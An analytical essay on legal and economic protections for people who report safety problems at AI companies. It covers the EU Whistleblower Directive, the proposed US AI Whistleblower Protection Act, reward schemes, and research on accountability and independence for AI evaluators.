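The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, though some member states may be slow to put this into national law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees. AIWI adds that it protects only people whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can therefore send a report to the EU's AI Office but can't rely on the directive if her employer dismisses her for it.

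The directive protects outside evaluators better than the American laws do. It covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and it also covers their employers. It forbids cancelling a contract for services early as a reprisal. If an AI company ended an evaluator's contract because one of the evaluator's staff had reported a breach, the evaluator might have a claim. A claim would be harder to bring if the company let a four-month contract expire and didn't offer another.

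The directive also protects a whistleblower who goes public if the authorities fail to act on her report in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. This protection is close to the fourth promise in the Right to Warn letter, but it applies only to breaches of EU law.

The AI Office lets people report and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It aims to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to explain what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Someone who reports a concern a week before a model's release may therefore not learn what the office has done until after the release.

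#### The proposed federal law

No general federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects people who report shareholder fraud at listed companies. Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, that should include Anthropic employees who report that the company misled investors about safety.

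Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft law, also contains whistleblower protections. Grassley's proposal was still not law in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

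The bill would protect employees who report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or their superiors. It covers reports of dangers to public safety, public health or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 people. But the employee must also show that the company failed to "appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete those words, because a company could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the law no longer protected the employee.

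They also want the bill to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. As drafted, the bill would not protect a METR researcher if a company cut off her access because she reported it, since she doesn't work for that company. Narrow definitions have excluded whistleblowers before. In 2010, Grassley and another senator complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the person worked for a subsidiary.

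Another gap is that the bill provides double back pay but doesn't mention shares, and courts haven't settled whether unvested stock counts. Suppose a researcher earns a salary of $300,000 and another $1 million a year in vesting shares. She loses her job and wins her case two years later, having missed $2.6 million in pay. Double back pay on her salary alone would be $1.2 million, less than half her loss. If her shares counted, she would receive $5.2 million.

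Even full compensation may come too late for the many AI researchers who work in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, because dismissal could force them to leave the country long before they win a case. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work while their complaints are pending. They also want Congress to ban contracts that discourage reporting, even unenforceable ones, because an employee who doesn't know that a clause is void may still obey it.

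Trade-secret law creates a similar difficulty. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. So an employee can't rely on that immunity when revealing a secret training method as evidence that a legal release is dangerous.

### Does protection change what people do?

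The most direct evidence on income comes from *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), which uses changes in unemployment benefits in different American states. Workers who expect higher benefits have less to lose if their employer dismisses them for complaining. When benefits rose, employees made more complaints about workplace safety to the federal regulator. This supports the claim that people report more when they expect to lose less by speaking up.

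Ordinary unemployment benefits would do little for AI researchers. California has long capped them at $450 a week for up to 26 weeks, or $11,700 in all. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. The full benefit would replace about two weeks of such an engineer's cash pay. A private fund could pay more, and AIWI already offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers. But a grant large enough to cover rent and legal fees would replace only a small part of most researchers' equity.

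#### Who exposes fraud

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost important responsibilities.

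Dyck and colleagues also found evidence that rewards lead more employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Such fraud is common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere, and the researchers found no sign that rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits. Health care may differ in other ways. For instance, its staff may be able to see false billing more easily. But the gap is large, and it appeared even though reporting often ended careers.

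#### False reports

Protection could also encourage false reports, for instance from employees who already expect to lose their jobs. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider (2020) tested this in *Whistleblower Protection: Theory and Experimental Evidence*. Participants in the laboratory experiment played employers who might break the rules, employees who might report them, and prosecutors who decided whether to investigate.

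The experiment compared two legal standards for protecting employees who report misconduct. One protected employees who could claim to believe there was misconduct, and the other required facts to support the report. The easier standard produced more true reports but also more false ones. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent to misconduct. The stricter standard reduced these problems.

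Legal protection can bring in more true reports and still lead to fewer discoveries if it also brings in many more false ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agency can investigate 100 reports a year and can't tell in advance which are true. Without protection it receives 100 true reports and 10 false ones, so it uncovers about 91 real violations. With protection it receives 150 true reports and 60 false ones, and uncovers only about 71. The agency would need more investigators, or a better way of sorting reports, to benefit from the extra true ones.

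SB 53, New York's law and the federal bill all protect employees whose belief is reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong. A rule that protected only correct warnings would suit AI badly, because an evaluator who estimates a 30% chance of disaster will usually see no disaster, even if her estimate was sound. The laboratory study measured reports of misconduct, which a prosecutor could check, whereas experts may still disagree about a model's dangers after a full investigation.

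#### Thirty famous cases

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. Because the record was often incomplete, they gave many results as ranges. The lower figure includes only known cases, and the upper figure also includes unclear ones.

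| | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| **Suffered a reprisal** | 57–67% |
| **Lost their job unfairly** | 20–30% |
| **Career suffered** | 43–57% |
| **Career benefited** | 17–30% |
| **Had a moral motive** | At least 87% |
| **Had a grudge** | At least 33% |
| **Fear of reprisal held them back** | 43–83% |
| **Doubt that anyone would act held them back** | 40–83% |

People were about as likely to doubt that anyone would act as to fear reprisal, and a ban on reprisals cannot remove that doubt. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider, which suggests that many went outside after their internal reports produced no result.

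A sample of famous cases probably exaggerates how often people who report wrongdoing suffer reprisals. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 200 of them suffer reprisals. Suppose also that 10% of those 200 become famous, because a dismissal makes a better news story, but only 2% of the other 800 do. The famous cases then include 20 people who suffered reprisals and 16 who didn't. A researcher who studied only those cases would find a reprisal rate of 56%, when the true rate was 20%. The 82% figure from Dyck and colleagues may have a similar bias, because it includes only people whose names became public.

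The finding about moral motives (87%) doesn't show that money matters little, because the sample consists of people who spoke. The model predicts that those who speak despite a large risk are the ones who care most. Thousands of their colleagues may have shared their moral concern but stayed silent to protect their pay. Beri and Baker collected what they could about silent colleagues, but had too little to publish separately.

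### How large a reward would have to be

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a case if the penalties exceed $1 million. Neither SB 53 nor the federal AI bill offers rewards. Beri and Baker recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers, at a higher rate than the SEC's unless the penalties are very large, because an AI researcher may be giving up an unusually lucrative career.

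Suppose a researcher is certain to lose $5 million in shares and future pay if she reports a violation, and has a one-in-five chance of an award. Financially, she breaks even only if the award is $25 million. For an award of that size, the penalty must be at least $83 million at the top award rate of 30% of the penalty, or $250 million at a rate of 10%.

The largest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The table shows what a 30% award would be worth to her if each of these laws offered one. The last row uses the EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose AI models, which is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

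| | Largest penalty | Award at 30% | Average value at a one-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needed to break even** | $83.3 million | $25 million | $5 million |
| **SB 53, one violation** | $1 million | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| **RAISE Act, repeat violation** | $3 million | $900,000 | $180,000 |
| **EU AI Act, company with $10 billion in revenue** | $300 million | $90 million | $18 million |

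California would have to prove 84 violations, and impose the maximum penalty for each, before a reward covered her loss. Protection from reprisals would lower that number. If a good law cut her chance of losing the $5 million to one in ten, a reward of $2.5 million would be enough, and a penalty of $8.3 million could pay for it. Rewards and a ban on reprisals therefore work better together than alone.

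A one-in-five chance may be optimistic. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, or about one award for every 530 tips, although many tips are worthless and most awards concern reports from earlier years. An insider with documents has much better odds than the average tipster, but she can't know them in advance.

Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report, but found conflicting evidence on whether rewards weaken moral motives. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm as long as the agency rejects them. Screening tips takes staff, however, and by one account the SEC's programme had only 30 to 50 people to handle tens of thousands of tips a year.

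Rewards also create a conflict of interest for overseers, because an evaluator who would receive millions for exposing a violation has a financial reason to find one. The SEC generally refuses awards to auditors and compliance staff for information they learn through their work, with exceptions such as when 120 days have passed since they told the company. Beri and Baker also suggest treating people differently if their job already gives them strong reasons to report. A similar rule for AI would let an engineer who stumbled on a hidden test result claim a reward at once, while the safety researcher who ran the test might have to wait or get nothing.

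A share of a penalty also cannot reward someone who warns of a danger that breaks no law, because there is no penalty to share. The Right to Warn letter expresses concern about such dangers. A government could pay people who warn of them from a separate fund, but someone would have to judge whether each warning was sound, often before anyone knew whether the danger was real.

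## What job and income security leaves untouched, and what it costs

A government could pay to remove all the financial pressures on one overseer. Suppose it guarantees an AI evaluator a good income for life, she sells her shares, and she is close enough to retirement not to want another job. In the model *V* > *p* × *L*, she then has no money to lose by reporting a problem.

She might soften her report anyway. Some of her friends work at the company, and she shares their belief that the world is safer if a careful company stays ahead of careless ones. Most people she respects worry about engineered viruses, so she rarely looks for other dangers. Her last two warnings changed nothing, and she doubts that a third would. The company can also still deny her access to its next model next year. A contract could prevent that, but it couldn't change her friendships or beliefs.

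### Friends and shared rewards

People generally want to keep the approval of those they answer to, whether or not money is at stake. Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes this as a basic assumption in the work of Philip Tetlock, one of the psychologists behind the idea of moral seduction. An Anthropic employee similarly wrote, in an online discussion of staff equity, that social and professional surroundings distort people's thinking far more than shares do. The employee may be underestimating the effect of shares, since people notice little of their own financial bias.

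Evaluators and company staff often know each other, but it is unclear how closely their circles overlap. Someone who hires for METR estimated that only two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. Another participant in the discussion disagreed because they recognised about half the staff as people who had been around the AI safety scene for four to eight years. Both could be right, because people can belong to a scene for years without having a job in it.

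Shared rewards can make a friendly group dishonest. In one laboratory game, people earned more if they reported a higher die roll. Groups whose members had to agree on a number to get paid lied significantly more than individuals acting alone. The members could chat beforehand, and in 51% of the 78 groups someone openly argued for lying.

But people are less likely to lie together when the lie hurts someone outside the group. In a similar game where every euro a liar gained was lost to a charity, groups were no more dishonest than individuals. A combined analysis of such experiments, with 10,923 participants, also found more joint lying when nobody outside the group suffered. People lied more when their partners lied, and more as the game went on. An unsafe AI model could hurt many people, but they are strangers to the overseers and may never come to harm, while the overseers deal in person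 with the colleagues who want the model released.

Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues (2020), in *Incentives for Dishonesty*, tested professional internal auditors, who check the organisations they work for. Each auditor reported how well other participants had done at a task. Auditors who shared a reward with the other participants overstated those participants' performance, and auditors who competed with them understated it. An AI company could therefore bias a safety team without threatening anyone's job, by giving the team a share of a bonus for the whole product group. A guaranteed salary with no bonus would remove that motive. None of these experiments tested whether people also lie for a shared reward that isn't money, such as seeing a friend's project succeed.

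### Agreement about which risks matter

Friendship may affect how an evaluator describes a danger, but a shared outlook can stop her from looking for it at all. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic who fears that AI could cause human extinction, places METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute in a "social cluster" of people with the same fear, but says these groups avoid mentioning extinction. If so, they are leaving out the risk that worries many of them most, perhaps to remain acceptable to companies and governments. The complaint only partly applies to METR's recent work, since METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic discussed the chance of a catastrophe from automated research.

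Kalkar and colleagues have almost the opposite worry. They think plans for independent evaluation focus too much on catastrophes caused by the most advanced models and neglect everyday harms, such as those caused by a model that screens job applicants. They warn that the field is open to "industry and ideological capture", and want lawmakers to decide which risks need independent checks. Evaluators would apply the lawmakers' criteria instead of choosing their own.

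This would make an evaluator's personal outlook matter less, but it would also make her less useful when she discovers a danger that lawmakers hadn't thought of. A rule could let her report such a danger separately, without letting her fail the system because of it.

### Staying silent because it seems pointless

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that employees learn silence from one another. Where managers dislike criticism, employees come to share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it makes no difference. Job security can weaken the first belief but not the second. Even among the famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, who did eventually speak up, many had held back because they doubted anyone would act.

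In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson described unspoken rules that employees follow even under a boss who has never punished anyone. A secure job might disprove one of these rules, that speaking up harms a career. But employees also believe they shouldn't embarrass a boss in public, go over the boss's head, criticise work the boss identifies with, or raise a problem without solid data or a solution.

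The demand for solid data is especially harmful in AI safety. An evaluator who thinks a model has a 15% chance of being seriously misused has no proof that it is dangerous and may not know how to fix it. If she waits for proof and a fix, the company may release the model before she speaks up. It could help if managers asked for her probability estimate rather than demanding proof, and if they had to answer each warning in writing. They could still reject the warning, but she would know that someone had considered it.

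### What academics do after tenure

Security can also make people work less. University professors are a useful test because many get a job for life partway through their careers, and researchers can count their publications before and after.

Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2016) followed academics who passed through the top 50 economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014 to test whether tenure leads people to pursue riskier ideas. If it does, academics should have more great successes and more failures after tenure. But both the number of publications and the share that became exceptionally influential peaked at tenure and then fell for a decade, while the number of poorly cited publications kept rising. The pattern was similar for people who took different lengths of time to get tenure, which suggests that age alone doesn't explain it.

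A larger study, *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Giorgio Tripodi and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable to tenure. It traced more than 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines. Their output again peaked just before tenure, then fell in subjects such as mathematics and sociology but stayed high in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry. Academics with tenure also did more novel research, although they produced fewer highly cited papers.

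The difference may arise because laboratory scientists must keep winning grants to pay for their teams and equipment, so a secure job doesn't free them from outside judgment. AI evaluators also need colleagues and expensive computing, which makes them more like biologists than mathematicians. Neither study examined whether academics became more willing to publish unwelcome results, so tenure may have made them franker while they published less. For an evaluator, though, doing less work can undo the benefit of candour, because if she runs only half the tests she should, she may miss a problem and sincerely report that she found nothing.

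### Fixed opinions and weak oversight

A secure evaluator may also refuse to change her mind. If she wrote last year that a safeguard works, admitting this year that it doesn't would embarrass her, even though nobody can dismiss her. But insecurity may make this worse, because an evaluator who could lose her job over a mistake has one more reason to hide it. Psych Safety describes research in which decision-makers with little job security and a sceptical board were the most stubborn in defending a failing choice.

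*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) discusses American intelligence analysts, whose job, like that of AI overseers, includes telling powerful people things they may not want to hear. The chapter warns that if analysts had the security of tenured professors, they might ignore the people they serve and start writing "only for each other". An AI evaluator with that security could similarly spend a year on an elegant test that helps no one decide whether to release a model.

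As evidence on the other side, the same chapter reports that independent central banks have managed the trade-off between inflation and unemployment better than banks under closer political control. But few AI overseers have a defined task or publish figures that outsiders can check, as central banks do. Giving narrower powers to officials whom voters can't remove, as Maskin and Tirole suggest, would limit the damage a bad overseer could do but wouldn't improve her work.

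### When having to explain improves judgment

One remedy is to make secure overseers justify their work. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). Having to explain a judgment helped most when people learned of this requirement before forming an opinion and didn't know what their audience thought. It also helped if the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared more about how people reached a judgment than about the judgment itself.

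These conditions matter because people look for the easiest way to satisfy an audience, and they can just agree with it if they know its opinion. When they don't know it and haven't yet committed to a position, they have to anticipate objections. Those who have already taken a position tend to spend their effort defending it. Tetlock added in an interview (Government Executive, 2017) that people must respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

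A company's own review of an evaluator's draft fails two of the main conditions, because the evaluator knows what the company would like to read and has already reached her conclusions. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over more accurate information.

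A more encouraging 2019 review of 266 experiments, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, found many benefits of accountability for individual decisions, but cautioned that they don't always carry over to public bodies.

*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* is closer to AI oversight because it tested professionals in the Netherlands. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence about the bankruptcy of a semi-public organisation, half of which suggested that its chief executive had mismanaged it. They then estimated how likely mismanagement was and explained their estimates. In the first two experiments, with students and professional regulators, people who read the damaging evidence last made harsher judgments, although everyone had read the same facts.

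Telling some of those participants that others would assess their judgment had no effect, apparently because many missed the message. The third experiment involved 85 judges and other legal professionals, some of whom expected to explain themselves face to face to peers and professors. That group remembered more of the evidence and made fewer mistakes, but was no better at weighing the two sides. The result favors face-to-face questioning by other experts over an accountability clause in a contract, though it comes from one small sample and an invented case.

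Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without reducing their number. An evaluator who expects blame for every missed danger can protect herself by raising more alarms about safe and dangerous systems alike, but as Tetlock and Mellers point out, she would be no better at telling them apart.

### Answering for method but not for findings

A rule could protect an overseer from reprisal for her findings while leaving her accountable for her method. A company couldn't punish an evaluator for concluding that its model is dangerous, but her employer could discipline her for skipping a test she had agreed to run, hiding a doubtful assumption or ignoring evidence against her view.

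American intelligence agencies have used similar standards since at least 2007. Analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, express their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. An analyst can do all of these and still reach a conclusion the president dislikes.

Judging an evaluator by whether events prove her right has two problems. Tetlock and Mellers note that a good warning can look false because it prevented the harm it predicted. If an evaluator reports that a model could help someone make a virus, and the company repairs its safeguards, no attack follows and she may look like an alarmist. People also learn to improve their scores without improving their work. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if profits rose each year, changed the timing of shipments to produce those increases. An evaluator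 could raise her accuracy score by making many easy predictions.

However, judging people by their method doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, compared people who expected to justify how they worked with people who expected to be judged only on their results. The differences were small, varied between experiments, and were as likely to favour judging by results as judging by method. This weakens the common view in earlier research that judging by method improves accuracy. The better argument for judging evaluators by method is that it gives them less reason to change an unwelcome conclusion.

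#### Peer review, published reasons and re-checks

A second expert can find errors that the first missed, as long as the two don't make the same assumptions. Suppose an evaluator overlooks a serious flaw in 20 out of 100 flawed models. A reviewer with a different background might notice 14 of those flaws, while a former colleague who thinks as she does might notice only four. AI safety is a small field, so organisations may have to recruit from computer security or biology to find reviewers who think differently.

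Publishing the reasons for a finding lets many more people look for errors. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to document the basis of every finding, favourable or not, and to record which version of a system they tested and what they left out. That would make it harder to hide a danger or apply an old result to a new model. But redactions like those in METR's November report would limit what readers could check.

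Re-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same chimney. An AI evaluator could likewise save the model version, the questions and the scoring rules so that someone else could repeat the test. Her interpretation of the results is harder to check, because two teams might agree that a model answered 40% of questions about dangerous viruses correctly, yet disagree about whether the model would help an amateur.

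### When the employer calls a critical report incompetent

Separating findings from method depends on the judgment of the person who does it. A company that dislikes a report will usually object to the method rather than the conclusion. It can complain that the evaluator used too few tests, misunderstood the product or overstated her confidence, and some of these complaints will be right. Tetlock and Mellers describe how colleagues can label dissenters "process deficient". They also note that supervisors with a firm view of the right answer may judge the method by whether it produced that answer.

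Even a perfectly fair reviewer can't prevent this if the company chooses which reports to challenge. Suppose evaluators write 50 critical reports and 50 favourable ones, and ten in each group contain a real mistake. If the company asks for a review of 40 critical reports and only five favourable ones, the reviewer would find about eight mistakes in the critical reports and one in the favourable ones. Every successful complaint would be justified, but evaluators would be found at fault for critical reports about eight times as often as for favourable ones, and their colleagues would notice.

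Reviewing a random selection of reports would remove this imbalance. The evaluator and the company could also agree on the method before either knows the results, which would make it harder for the company to call the test incompetent later. But some of the most important findings can't be planned for. An evaluator might see a model do something alarming during an unrelated exercise. She would need permission to report the observation, clearly marked as preliminary.

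An outside body could decide disputes about competence, so that neither the company nor the evaluator's employer has the last word. California took a step in this direction with the version of SB 813 it passed in September 2026. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the bill lets evaluation organisations earn a state designation by showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods". The designation covers organisations, not individual evaluators, and AI companies don't have to use designated organisations.

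A record of past predictions would give an individual evaluator some protection too. Events can't settle most of her judgments about catastrophes, but she could also make predictions that can be checked within weeks, such as how many users will get past a new safeguard in its first month. Tetlock and Mellers argue that rewarding accuracy can compensate dissenters whom colleagues have unfairly dismissed as careless. After 50 such predictions, the evaluator would have evidence of her competence that didn't depend on her employer's opinion. That evidence would make it harder to call her incompetent for warning of a catastrophe, though it wouldn't prove the warning right.
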